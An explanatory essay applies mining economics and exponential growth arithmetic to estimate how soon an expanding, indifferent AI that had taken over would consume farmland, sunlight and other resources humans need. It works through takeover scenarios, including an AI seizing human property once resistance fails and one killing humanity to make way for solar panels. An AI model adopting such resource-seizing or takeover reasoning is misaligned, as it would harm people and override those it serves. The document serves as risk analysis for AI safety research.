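# Cheapest-first resource extraction and when an expanding AI would reach resources humans depend on

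## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Industry needs energy, materials, land and somewhere to put its waste. People need some of the same things to stay alive. If an AI controlled industry and kept expanding it, its needs would grow every year and could eventually extend to the farmland, water, air and sunlight that humans live on. How soon that happened would depend partly on which resources the AI used first. Economists have studied the order in which mines and oil wells are used for about a century, and they usually find that cheap deposits tend to be used before costly ones. This suggests that humans might be safe for a while if the resources they depend on are expensive to take.

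An expanding AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, that controls industry and reinvests most of its output in more industry. An indifferent AI gives no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. In a takeover, AIs gain effectively all power against the wishes of the humans who held it. These three need not occur together. An AI could expand under human control, or it could take over and then protect people because it valued them. The hard case is an expanding, indifferent AI after a takeover, because neither law nor affection for people would restrain it.

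Some writers expect even that AI to leave Earth alone, because space is vast. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took roughly this view in 2017, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. He wrote that space offers robots far more than the biosphere does, and that most AIs would be more interested in building self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. A forum essay, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), adds that fighting humans over Earth would use up more resources than fetching the same materials elsewhere.

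Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI could harvest both Earth and space, taking any resource that yields more than the AI would use up reaching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output, just as a billionaire does not hand over $77 merely because he has billions more.

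Soares and Yudkowsky are right on the narrow point that abundance elsewhere is no reason to pass up something useful here. But their test determines whether an AI would ever take a resource and gives little indication of when, and no AI could build everything at once. "Cheapest first" also doesn't clearly favour humans. A commenter under the separation essay pointed out that, for anyone starting from Earth, things on Earth are easier to get than things in space. The blog post *The Limits to AIs* predicts that AIs will skip fossil fuels and uranium and use the easiest large source of energy on the planet, sunlight, which they would collect with solar panels that take up land.

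People also disagree about how fast an AI could build. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI kills humanity in 2030, when people get in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh (2026) replies in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that moving the material for a machine civilisation across the globe takes a long time, and that such scenarios badly understate material bottlenecks.

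Would an expanding, indifferent AI spare humans early on, and if so, for how long? How do the answers change with the AI's patience and with how fast its industry grows?

Forecasts of a clash over resources assume an AI with a goal that more resources always serve better. Energy, materials and machines help with almost any large goal, so AIs with very different goals would all have reason to gather them, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example that even an AI with the job of cleaning a factory does better if it can amass the inputs the job takes. The forecasts do not apply to an AI that would settle for one solar panel in the woods. Yudkowsky replies to people who hope for such an AI that its developer would call it a failure and build another.

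### Stocks, flows and sinks

A stock is a finite deposit, such as an oil field or a body of copper ore. Anything one user extracts is no longer available for others to extract.

A flow is a supply that renews itself, such as sunlight. Nobody can use up next year's sunlight this year, but the amount available at any moment is limited, so one user can deprive another immediately. If an AI covers a field with solar panels, the crops under them lose their light that day, whereas if it drains an oil field, people feel the loss later, when they would have wanted the oil.

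Many resources have features of both. An aquifer refills from rain, but often so slowly that farmers who pump heavily are in effect running down a stock.

A sink absorbs waste or heat. A kitchen drain, for example, carries away water from a running tap until the water arrives faster than it can leave, and then it overflows. The atmosphere absorbs exhaust gases, and the Earth sheds heat to space. Unlike mines and fields, sinks are usually unowned and unguarded, so a polluter pays almost nothing to fill one, however much damage follows.

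### Extraction cost and cost of access

Extraction cost is the labour, energy and equipment needed to obtain one unit of a resource. Apples on the low branches take a minute to pick, while those at the top require a ladder and some risk. Because extraction cost is defined by physical effort, the term applies even to an AI with no use for money.

Scarcity rent is the value of a unit left in the ground, which is its price minus its extraction cost. Suppose a farmer with a gravel pit sells a load for $100 and spends $60 digging it out. The other $40 is the scarcity rent, which the farmer gives up by selling today instead of later. Harold Hotelling based a theory of mining on this quantity in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). *Why wait?* (2026) sets out a version in which the rent on a resource that runs out rises each year at the discount rate, a result known as Hotelling's rule.

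Cost of access is extraction cost plus the cost of getting past the current owner or user, whether by payment, law or force. A bicycle chained up outside a shop has a low extraction cost, because riding it away takes almost no effort, but the chain, the owner and the police raise its cost of access.

Market price is the cost of getting a resource in one particular way, by paying its owner. Thompson gives the case of an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, where humans own the zinc. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing is the better option if nobody responds, because the AI avoids the market price, but buying is better than stealing and getting caught. So the AI buys as long as humans can and will punish theft. If *c* is the extraction cost, *R* the extra payment that would satisfy the owner and *F* the cost of overcoming the owner by force (including any punishment), the cost of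 access is *c* plus the smaller of *R* and *F*. The market price is *c* + *R*, which no longer determines the cost of access once *F* falls below *R*.

Invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose a tonne of zinc sits in a warehouse. The owner wants $2,950 for it, and loading and hauling it costs another $50. Mining and refining a tonne from unclaimed ore costs $2,000. While police and courts function, stealing the warehouse zinc carries an expected penalty of $10,000. After a takeover, overcoming the owner's resistance costs $100.

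| Way of getting a tonne of zinc | Before a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Mine unclaimed ore | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Buy from the warehouse | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Take from the warehouse | $10,050 | $150 |

Before the takeover, the AI digs a mine to get zinc because the owner of a warehouse that stores it can refuse to hand it over. After the takeover, the owner can no longer refuse, so the AI empties the warehouse first, even though the zinc is in the same places as before.

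Much of what humans use resembles the zinc in the warehouse. Farmland is already level, cleared and drained, and usually has a road running to it. Copper ore is mostly rock, while the copper in household wiring is nearly pure. Power lines already connect generators to places where people wanted electricity. In purely physical terms, these are some of the cheapest resources on Earth to exploit, because people have already done the work of preparing them. Ownership and resistance make them costly. In a ranking of resources from the lowest cost of access to the highest (the cost order), human property sits near the high-cost end while humans can defend it, and a good deal of it could move to the low-cost end when they cannot.

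The two camps also disagree about *F*. The separation essay assumes that it stays large enough that fighting over Earth is never worthwhile. Critics in the comments reply that taking things from humans would hardly count as competition for a superintelligence. The fallback argument for separation is that humans need only be "marginally harder to disassemble" than everything else to gain time. This is a fair claim about the cost order, but it promises only a delay, whose length depends on how soon the AI would finish with everything cheaper.

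### Patience, growth and backstops

The discount rate is how much less a gain counts for each year it is delayed. Someone who values $95 today the same as $100 in a year has a discount rate of about 5 percent. The effect compounds, so at that rate a gain 50 years away counts for about a twelfth of its face value. A patient AI is one with a low discount rate. The rate can reflect circumstances rather than temperament, since anyone who may lose everything next year has good reason to prefer gains this year.

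The growth rate, *g*, is the yearly rate at which an economy expands, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 / *g*. Savings that earn 2 percent a year double in about 35 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that world energy use grew 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, a rate that doubles it every 32 years. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would grow at about 0.59 a year, doubling every 14 months, if it reinvested everything, used present production methods and ran its plants around the clock with realistic downtime. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), think that with better technology the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. The slowest and fastest of these doubling times differ by a factor of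 at least several hundred, so a resource spared for ten doublings could be spared for three centuries or for a few months.

A backstop is a costly but practically unlimited substitute that replaces cheaper deposits when they run out. For a seaside town with failing wells, the backstop is desalinated seawater. Nobody will pay more for well water than for desalinated water, so the backstop caps the price of well water and limits how deep a well is worth drilling. An expanding AI would likewise have to decide how far to move from cheaper to costlier deposits before switching to a backstop.

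A resource is "practically unlimited" only relative to demand. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors, holds more than twenty million times the energy of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. They still class it as finite because steady exponential growth in demand would eventually exhaust it.

### What humans need to survive

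People can live without most of what industry makes. They cannot live without:

- land that will grow food;
- fresh water, for drinking and for crops;
- temperatures that people and crops can tolerate;
- breathable air;
- sunlight, mainly for the sake of the plants;
- some energy for cooking, heating, pumping water and moving food around.

Human survival takes far less energy than present living standards do. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's arithmetic about 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. Over a year that comes to about 25 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's present energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, about 25 times as much.

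However, 800 gigawatts is too low an estimate of the energy people need to survive, because it includes the energy in food but not the energy needed to produce it. Crops store at most a few percent of the sunlight that falls on them, and present harvests depend on synthetic fertiliser, diesel and pumped water. If the world's energy supply fell overnight to 25 exajoules a year, a great many people would starve. Keeping the present population alive would take somewhere between that amount and what the world uses now, depending on how much time people had to adapt.

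An AI could leave enough resources for a few million people and still cause billions of deaths, so whether the species survives and whether the people now alive survive are separate questions.

Several needs on the list could go unmet even if nobody took anything from humans. Air and temperature depend on sinks, and an AI that left farms alone could still ruin the harvest by overloading them. In a reply under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and more plausible than an AI walling off the Sun.

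### How far economists have taken the question

No published paper appears to apply Hotelling's rule to an AI takeover, though separate papers cover parts of the question. Thompson, who remarks that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, works out when a powerful AI would trade with humans and when it would rob them. This is relevant to the cost of access but not to the order in which deposits run out. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how soon growing demand would exhaust the Earth's energy, but they set aside agriculture, pollution and climate, which involve most human needs. Binder does not consider a takeover, but allows for worsening deposits and finds that they slow an automated economy only slightly for metals and more for oil and gas.

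*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI-controlled economy whose side effects on the Earth's environment gradually come to threaten human existence. In that scenario, the yearly risk of extinction rises with total consumption, regardless of which resources are used, so extracting the cheapest resources first does not affect the risk.

Applying depletion theory to an expanding AI takes some care, because the theory was developed for markets with secure owners. Hotelling's mine owner can wait for a better price because the ore will still be theirs next year. Humans would not have that assurance after a takeover, and an AI with rivals might not have it either.

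## Why the cheapest deposits are used first, and when they are not

The theory of mining begins with an owner who is sure of keeping a deposit and has to decide when to sell its contents. Suppose a farmer's gravel sells for $100 a load and costs $60 to dig out. A load sold today brings in $40 of scarcity rent, which is worth $42 next year at a discount rate of 5 percent. So the farmer gains by waiting only if next year's price will be above $102.

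Every other owner of a gravel pit does the same sum. If they all expect $110 next year, they hold gravel back, and the shortage pushes up today's price. If they expect the price to stay at $100, they all try to sell now, and today's price falls. The market settles only where selling and waiting pay equally well, which requires the rent to grow at the discount rate:

*p*(*t*) − *c* = *k* e^(*rt*)

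Here *p*(*t*) is the price after *t* years, *c* the extraction cost, *r* the discount rate and *k* today's rent. This is Hotelling's rule, which *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) describes as the theoretical core of the economics of nonrenewable resources. Only the rent grows at the rate *r*. The cost of digging gravel stays the same, so its price rises by just 2 percent in the first year.

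The rule gives the rent's growth rate but not its starting level, which depends on how much gravel there is and what could replace it. Suppose the backstop for gravel is crushed rock at $200 a load, so the rent cannot go above $140. A rent that starts at $40 and grows continuously at 5 percent a year reaches that limit in about 25 years, which is when the pits should run out. Today's price has to be higher if buyers would empty the pits sooner than that, and lower if some gravel would still be unsold when crushed rock takes over.

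Hart (2016) points out in *Non-renewable resources in the long run* that real metal and energy prices show no such long-run rise. The formula is therefore a poor forecast of prices, but the reasoning behind it is useful here because an AI that controlled all industry would still have to choose between using a unit now and keeping it, even if it had no competitors or customers. Chakravorty, Krulce and Roumasset derive the same rule in *Specialization and Nonrenewable Resources* for a single planner who wants the most benefit from a set of deposits.

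### The order of several deposits

Herfindahl (1967), in *Depletion and economic theory*, considered several deposits that differ only in extraction cost. If the discount rate is positive, industry should empty the cheapest deposit first, then the next cheapest, and so on. Solow and Wan reached the same result in 1976.

Sinn (1981), in *The Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, gives a short proof that the best plan uses the cheapest deposits first. Suppose a plan takes a unit from a costly deposit early and a unit from a cheap deposit later. Swapping the two gives users the same amounts on the same days but delays the higher cost, which then counts for less. Any plan that uses deposits out of order contains such a pair, so it can be improved by the same swap.

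If the costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂, with *c*₂ the larger, and the dates are *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *t*₂ the later, the swap saves

(*c*₂ − *c*₁)(e^(−*r t*₁) − e^(−*r t*₂))

which is positive whenever *r* is.

Suppose an AI needs one unit of metal now and another in ten years. One deposit costs 10 a unit and the other costs 30. At a continuous discount rate of 10 percent, a cost ten years away counts for e^(−1), or about 37 percent, of its face value. Using the cheap deposit first costs 10 + 30 × 0.37, or about 21.0 in present value. Using the costly deposit first costs 30 + 10 × 0.37, or about 33.7. At a discount rate of zero, both orders cost 40.

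| Discount rate | Cheap deposit first | Costly deposit first | Saved by going cheap first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.00 | 40.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 37.15 | 39.05 | 1.90 |
| 5% | 28.20 | 36.07 | 7.87 |
| 10% | 21.04 | 33.68 | 12.64 |
| 59% | 10.08 | 30.03 | 19.95 |

At a rate of 1 percent, using the cheaper deposit first saves less than 5 percent of the total cost, even though the other deposit costs three times as much. An AI with a rate that low would depart from the cost order for quite a small reason.

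Hotelling's rule explains why the costly deposit stays closed until the cheap one runs out. Suppose the cheap ore costs 10 to dig out and will run out in ten years, while ore that costs 30 is practically unlimited. A unit of cheap ore kept until then would save 20, which is worth 7.36 today at a 10 percent rate. Using that unit now therefore costs 17.36: 10 to dig it out, plus a rent of 7.36 for the later saving that the AI gives up. This full cost rises with the rent and reaches 30 on the day the cheap deposit runs out. Until then it stays below 30, so nobody mines the costly ore. Chakravorty and colleagues prove a more general version, in which two resources can supply the same use at the same time only if their costs and their rents are equal.

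The swap works just as well for cost of access, so after a takeover the best plan might put some human property first.

Sinn stresses that the proof holds under any market structure and however prices change, so it would hold for an AI that owned everything. It does require that both deposits serve the same purpose and that either can deliver on either date. The cost of a unit must not depend on how fast the AI is working the deposit or how much it has already taken, and a cost must count for less the later it comes.

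### The rate an expanding AI would use

People often discount the future because they are impatient. An expanding AI could have no impatience and still use a high discount rate, because it would have useful work for its equipment while it waited.

Suppose extracting each unit wears out 10 machines at the cheap deposit and 30 at the costly one. By starting with the cheap deposit, the AI keeps 20 machines that it can use to build more. In an economy that grows 10 percent a year, the 20 become about 54 in ten years. The AI can then wear out the extra 20 at the costly deposit and have 34 left. At 59 percent a year, the rate Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, the 20 become about 7,300 in ten years.

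So as long as the AI can reinvest, the relevant rate is the return on its capital. *Factor Intensity and Order of Resource Extraction* (Freni, 2009) models this return separately from impatience. Consumers discount the future at one rate, and stored capital grows at a higher one. The scarcity rent, measured in units of output, rises at the growth rate of capital, and the consumers' discount rate does not appear in the formula. Freni does not even assume that consumers are impatient. Their patience does affect how much they consume and save.

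The return on adding machines would fall once an AI had filled the places where they could usefully go. A patient AI's discount rate would then drop towards zero, and its reason for taking cheap deposits first would fade. An AI with some impatience of its own would keep discounting the future, but at a lower rate set by that impatience.

The cost of a machine's time can change too. Sinn, following work by Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long, treats extraction cost as the labour a deposit requires multiplied by the wage, and finds that the order of extraction depends only on the discounted wage. For an automated industry, the equivalent of the wage is the value of a machine-hour. Suppose the cheap ore takes 10 machine-hours a unit, the costly ore takes 30, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. If the value of a machine-hour also rises by 10 percent a year, the order makes no difference. If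 it rises by 15 percent, the costly deposit should go first, because it needs more hours and the present value of an hour is lowest now. The present value of the total cost is then 46.5 if the costly deposit goes first and 59.5 if the cheap one does.

In a growing robot industry, the value of a machine-hour would more likely fall, since there would be more machines every year. A fall of 10 percent a year, on top of the 10 percent discount rate, widens the advantage of the usual order to 14.1 against 31.4. This is a fairly strong reason to expect an expanding AI to care about cost order. The order would reverse only if extraction needed an input whose supply the AI could not increase, such as skilled human workers before it could replace them.

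### When a costly deposit goes first or alongside

Kemp and Long (1980), in *On Two Folk Theorems Concerning the Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, were the first to show that the cheapest-first order can fail in a model of a whole economy. For example, suppose the people of an island have 30 hours of labour a year and need coal for heat. A good seam holds 3 tonnes, which take 10 hours each to dig. A poor seam holds 1 tonne, which takes 30 hours. If the islanders dig the good seam first, they have 3 tonnes this year and 1 tonne next year. If they spend half of each year on each seam, they have 2 tonnes both years. Unless they can store coal, most people would prefer the second plan, because it gives them two tolerable winters instead of a warm one and a freezing one.

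Lewis (1982), in *Sufficient Conditions for Extracting Least Cost Resource First*, attributes Kemp and Long's result to the fact that people in their economy can save only by leaving coal in the ground. If the islanders could turn coal into tools that help make more tools, they should dig the good seam first, live on part of the output and invest the rest. Lewis proves that productive capital of this kind is enough to restore the strict order. An expanding AI by definition turns output into productive capital, so the wish for even consumption would give it little reason to depart from that order.

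That defence does not cover every case. *Does Productive Capital Affect the Order of Resource Exploitation?* (Favard, 2000) finds that if the costly substitute is scarce, it is always best to use it alongside a cheaper stock, even when people can accumulate capital. *On the Optimal Order of Natural Resource Use* (Amigues, Favard and colleagues, 1996; final version 1998) shows that when a costly substitute never runs out but can be supplied only at a limited rate, industry may do best to start using it before touching a cheaper source.

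Sunlight on a given area of land is a substitute of this sort. Fuel left in the ground can be used later, but unused sunlight is lost, so it can make sense to build solar fields before the cheap fuel runs out, even if solar energy costs more. Suppose fuel from a cheap deposit costs 10 a unit and will run out in ten years, after which the AI will have to use a plentiful source that costs 30. Solar fields could provide a limited amount of energy each year at 15 a unit. Using a unit of solar energy today costs 5 more than using a unit of fuel, but it saves that fuel for later. In ten years, the saved unit will replace one that costs 30, saving 20, which is worth 7.36 today at a 10 percent rate. The AI therefore gains 2.36 per unit by building solar fields immediately, while the cheap deposit is still almost full.

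In this example, a more patient AI would build the solar fields sooner. An AI with a discount rate above about 14 percent would value the later saving at less than 5 and would burn the fuel first. Rapid growth complicates this because it raises the discount rate but also empties the deposit sooner. If the fuel would last only two years, even an AI with a discount rate of 59 percent would value the saving at 6.15 and would build the solar fields immediately. An AI could therefore want land for solar panels long before it ran short of cheap fuel.

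Resources also have more than one use. Chakravorty and Krulce (1994), in *Heterogeneous Demand and Order of Resource Extraction*, modeled two fuels and two uses, with oil the cheaper fuel in both. In their model, coal always comes into use before the oil runs out. Suppose oil costs 10 a unit for vehicles and 10 for power stations, counting both extraction and conversion. Coal costs 12 for power stations but 30 for vehicles, because it has to be turned into liquid first. Switching a power station to coal costs only 2 a unit more and frees oil for vehicles, where it saves 20 compared with coal. If the rent on oil exceeds the rent on coal by 1 today, and the difference grows at 10 percent a year, power stations switch to coal after about 7 years and vehicles after about 30. Both fuels are in use for the 23 years in between.

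Distance has a similar effect. Chakravorty and colleagues compare their model with work on rubbish dumps, in which towns rank the dumps differently because they are different distances from them. An AI with factories in several places would likewise rank deposits by cost differently for each factory. Metal in the asteroid belt could be the cheapest supply for a factory there and among the most expensive for a factory in Ohio. The claims that space is cheaper and that Earth is cheaper could then each be right for some factories, and the AI would mine in both places.

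A deposit can be cheaper in every respect and still have to wait when cost is not a single number. In Freni's model, extraction takes labour and land, and as deposits run down, labour becomes dearer and land cheaper. A deposit that relies heavily on land is therefore worth postponing, even if it needs less land and less labour than its rival. If the better deposit is large enough, industry may start on it, switch to the worse one, and later return. Im, Chakravorty and Roumasset found that extraction of a deposit can also be interrupted when the resource has several uses.

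Uncertainty about the size of deposits can also change the order, because mining a deposit reveals something about how much it holds. *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* shows that the value of this information may justify starting with a costlier deposit. An AI would presumably survey the ground well, so this exception may matter less over time, but it could apply to early mining in unexplored places.

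### The cost of opening a deposit

Most mines and oil fields cost a lot to open and much less to run. Always choosing the source with the cheapest next unit is therefore a mistake, because it never picks a source that starts out expensive and becomes cheap. *The Optimal Development of Resource Pools* (Weitzman, 1976) shows that the best plan always draws on the source with the lowest "implicit cost". This is the average cost of a source's next run of units, with later units given less weight, for the length of run that makes this average lowest.

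Suppose one source always costs 20 a unit. A second, very large source costs 50 for the first unit, which includes building the mine, and 5 for every unit after that. If a cost one period away counts for 90 percent of a cost today, the implicit cost of the second source is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and it should be used first. If a cost one period away counts for only half, the implicit cost is 27.5, and the source at 20 should be used first. The two sources tie when next period's costs count for two thirds.

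An asteroid mine would resemble the source that costs 50 to start, because the AI would have to build launchers, ships and a refinery before the first kilogram arrived. Scrap metal in a city, or an existing copper mine, would resemble the source that costs a steady 20. The high discount rate that makes an expanding AI care about cost order also gives it a reason to prefer sources that are already open, and on Earth it is usually humans who have opened them. This is a reason to doubt that the AI would look to space first, at least while its industry was growing quickly.

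Weitzman's rule assumes that demand and the discount rate stay constant. He knew of no comparably precise rule for varying demand, and an expanding AI's demand would vary by definition. The implicit cost is still a sensible guide to which sources look attractive, but it does not give the exact order of use for a growing economy.

Set-up costs also create a difference between an AI and a mining industry. When deposits are identical and each is costly to open, the best plan is to work them one after another, which delays each set-up cost as long as possible. *Once-and-for-All Costs and Exhaustible Resource Markets* (Fischer, 1998) proves that competing firms cannot carry out this plan. If the supply of deposits is endless, sales at the plan's prices never cover the cost of opening a deposit, and if the supply is limited, the owners' incentives conflict with the plan. *Set-up costs and the existence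 of competitive equilibrium* (Holland, 2003) shows that this result is sensitive to Fischer's assumption that firms can extract as fast as they like. An AI in sole control could follow the plan whether or not that assumption holds, since it would not need each mine to make a profit. The disorderly way human companies open mines is therefore weak evidence about how such an AI would do it.

### Fast demand opens several deposits at once

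In the basic theory, the cheap deposit meets all demand until it runs out. No real deposit can do this, because a mine has room for only so many diggers and an oil well has only so much pressure behind it. Holland (2003), in *Extraction capacity and the optimal order of extraction*, finds that a limit on the speed of extraction is enough to break the cheapest-first rule, without the economy-wide effects that Kemp and Long relied on. It can even be right to begin a slow, costly deposit before a cheap one. The cheap ore will still be there when demand outgrows what the costly deposit can deliver, but any capacity the costly deposit leaves unused in one year can't be recovered later.

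More commonly, the AI uses several deposits at once. Suppose the next unit from deposit A costs 10 plus 2 for every unit the AI is already taking from A that year. Deposit B works the same way but starts from 30. When the AI needs 8 units a year, it takes them all from A, where even the last one costs less than 30. At 10 units a year, another unit from A would cost 30, the same as the first unit from B. Beyond that, the cheapest plan is to split extraction so that the next unit costs the same from either deposit.

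| Units needed each year | From A | From B | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 505 | 495 | 1,020 |

At a demand of 1,000 units a year, the AI takes almost as much from B as from A, even though B's first unit costs three times as much as A's. This calculation does not include the amount left in A. For deposits of similar size, adding scarcity rents would generally shift more extraction to B, because the better ore normally has the higher rent, which adds to the cost of using each unit of A.

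*Capacity constraints and the production of nonrenewable resources* (1987), from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, each deposit needs its own equipment, which has no resale value. Installing enough equipment to empty the best deposit quickly would be wasteful, because all of it would then be abandoned. Industry therefore works deposits of different quality at the same time, and the better ones run out first. The cheapest deposits are still emptied first, but they aren't necessarily opened first, and the opening date matters more to people living on top of a costly deposit.

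In *Depletion and Development* (Venables, 2011), for example, an oil company that pumps a field too fast gets less oil in total. Fields therefore decline gradually, and the company has to open new ones while the old ones are still producing. Opening fields costs more than pumping them. Worldwide, finding and developing new oil cost about $21 a barrel between 2006 and 2009, compared with $11 for extracting it.

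Venables's equations imply that if open fields decline by 5 percent a year and demand grows by 2 percent, the industry has to open new fields equal to 7 percent of its open reserves every year. If demand grows by 59 percent a year, it has to open new fields equal to 64 percent. The industry still starts with the fields that are cheapest to open, but it moves on to more expensive ones much faster, while a lot of oil remains in the fields already open.

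The same thing happens with deposits A and B if demand grows. Suppose A holds 1,000 units and the AI begins by using 5 a year. If B's first unit costs 30 to extract, the AI starts using B when demand reaches 10 a year, twice the starting rate. At 2 percent growth this takes 35 years, and the AI has used a quarter of A by then. At 59 percent it takes 14 months, and the AI has used less than 1 percent of A.

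More generally, if *D*₀ is demand at the start and *D** is the demand at which B opens, the AI will have taken (*D** − *D*₀)/*g* from A when it opens B. Faster growth makes this number smaller. Changing the cost of B's first unit, and leaving scarcity rents aside, gives these results:

| Cost of B's first unit | B opens at 2% growth | B opens at 59% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | At once | At once |
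| 30 | After 35 years, with 25% of A gone | After 14 months, with under 1% of A gone |
| 1,000 | After 80 years, with A empty | After 8 years, with 83% of A gone |

The row for 11 counts against the argument that humans need only be "marginally harder to disassemble" than everything else. If B costs 10 percent more than A, the AI opens both on the first day, because it already needs more than A can cheaply supply. If B costs a hundred times as much as A, the AI opens it after eight years at the faster growth rate, once it has used most of A.

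An AI could try adding shafts and better machines at A so that costs rose less steeply as it extracted faster. If it halved the steepness, it could extract from A twice as fast before B became worth opening. But demand would reach that new rate after one more doubling, so the improvement would delay the opening of B by 35 years in the slow case and 14 months in the fast one. To keep B closed, the AI would have to halve the steepness again each time its economy doubled.

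Sunlight in space is so abundant that an AI could perhaps keep adding collectors for a long time without the next one costing much more than the last, and the cheapest-first order would then hold up well. It would not hold up well for sources whose output is hard to increase quickly. An AI using those sources could go elsewhere first and still come here soon afterward. It might start elsewhere in January, find by the following spring that the supply there cannot grow fast enough, and begin work here with most of the cheaper material still untouched.

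## How growth rates decide how long a cheap resource lasts

Suppose a builder has 1,000 loads of gravel, uses one load in the first year, and doubles the amount every year after that. Ten years would take 1,023 loads, so the pile runs out late in the tenth year. At the end of the ninth year, almost half is still there. A second pile of the same size would last about one more year, and a pile of a million loads would last about 20 years in all.

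An AI whose industry kept doubling would use up cheap resources in much the same way. The time before it turned to resources humans need would depend far more on how often its industry doubled than on the amount of cheap resources available.

### The time to use up a stock

If yearly use starts at *q* and grows at rate *g*, it reaches *q* e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Adding up all the use between now and year *T* gives (*q*/*g*)(e^(*gT*) − 1). A stock *S* runs out when this total equals *S*, which happens at

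*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gS*/*q*)

The ratio *S*/*q* is the number of years the stock would last if use never grew. The physicist Albert Bartlett called *T* the "exponential expiration time" in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), and saw little sign that the political and business leaders who called for endless growth knew the formula. He acknowledged in *Arithmetic, Population, and Energy* that he had derived it without knowing that R. T. Robiscoe had published it in 1973.

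| Growth rate of use | Doubling time | Stock worth 100 years of present use | Stock worth 1,000 years | Stock worth 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.03 a year | 23 years | 46 years | 114 years | 344 years |
| 0.32 a year | 2.2 years | 11 years | 18 years | 40 years |
| 0.59 a year | 1.2 years | 6.9 years | 10.8 years | 22.5 years |
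| 8.3 a year | 1 month | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 36 a year | 1 week | 12 weeks | 15 weeks | 25 weeks |

*T* grows only with the logarithm of the stock. Once growth is under way, a stock a thousand times larger lasts just ten doublings longer, because ten doublings multiply use by 1,024. Ten doublings take about 230 years at 3 percent growth, but only ten weeks if use doubles every week.

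An error in the growth rate therefore matters more than an error in the size of the stock. At a growth rate of 0.59, the 1,000-year stock lasts 10.8 years. Doubling the stock, or using it twice as efficiently, extends that to 12.0 years, while doubling the growth rate cuts it to 6.0.

The formula assumes that use grows at a steady rate and that all of it comes from this one stock. An AI that also drew on other deposits would make this one last longer but reach the others sooner.

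Demand can outgrow a flow, such as a river, even though a flow has no total to use up. If *F* is the yearly flow, demand reaches *F* after (1/*g*) ln(*F*/*q*) years. An AI that used a thousandth of a river's flow would need all of it after its demand doubled ten times, which would take about 12 years if *g* is 0.59.

### How Binder calculates a growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, list the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. He uses American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. This gives more detail than many growth forecasts, which lump all workers together as "labour" and all equipment as "capital".

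*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a shorter account of the work, mentions an early success of the method. Wassily Leontief, who developed it in the 1930s, used input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This is a good sign, though the economy of 1950 still had human workers and customers.

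A small example shows how to calculate a growth rate from the tables. Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines. Each can make two tonnes of steel a year or use two tonnes of steel to build one new machine a year. If 50 machines make steel and 50 build machines, there is exactly enough steel to build 50 new machines a year. If 10 machines wear out each year, the net gain is 40, a growth rate of 40% a year. Any other split gives slower growth, because some steel goes unused if 70 machines make it, and there isn't enough if only 30 do.

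For hundreds of industries, the same balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is what industries use up in producing it, *Dx* replaces equipment that wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment and buildings that an economy growing at rate *g* needs. Nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest *g* that such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's result, construction rises from under 5 percent of output today to about 20 percent at the fastest rate, and machinery rises from 1 percent to 17 percent.

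If labour cost nothing, this economy would grow at 0.85 a year. Binder then subtracts the costs that a real automated economy would face:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 0.79 a year | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy as well | 0.70 a year | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and delivery as well | 0.59 a year | 1.2 years |
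| Some output consumed as well | 0.32 a year | 2.2 years |

All these figures are for "emergency utilization", Binder's term for running plants around the clock except during maintenance. With delays included but no consumption, the growth rate is 0.45 at today's working hours and 0.95 if no plant ever stops. Because growth compounds continuously, a rate of 0.59 makes the economy about 80 percent larger after a year.

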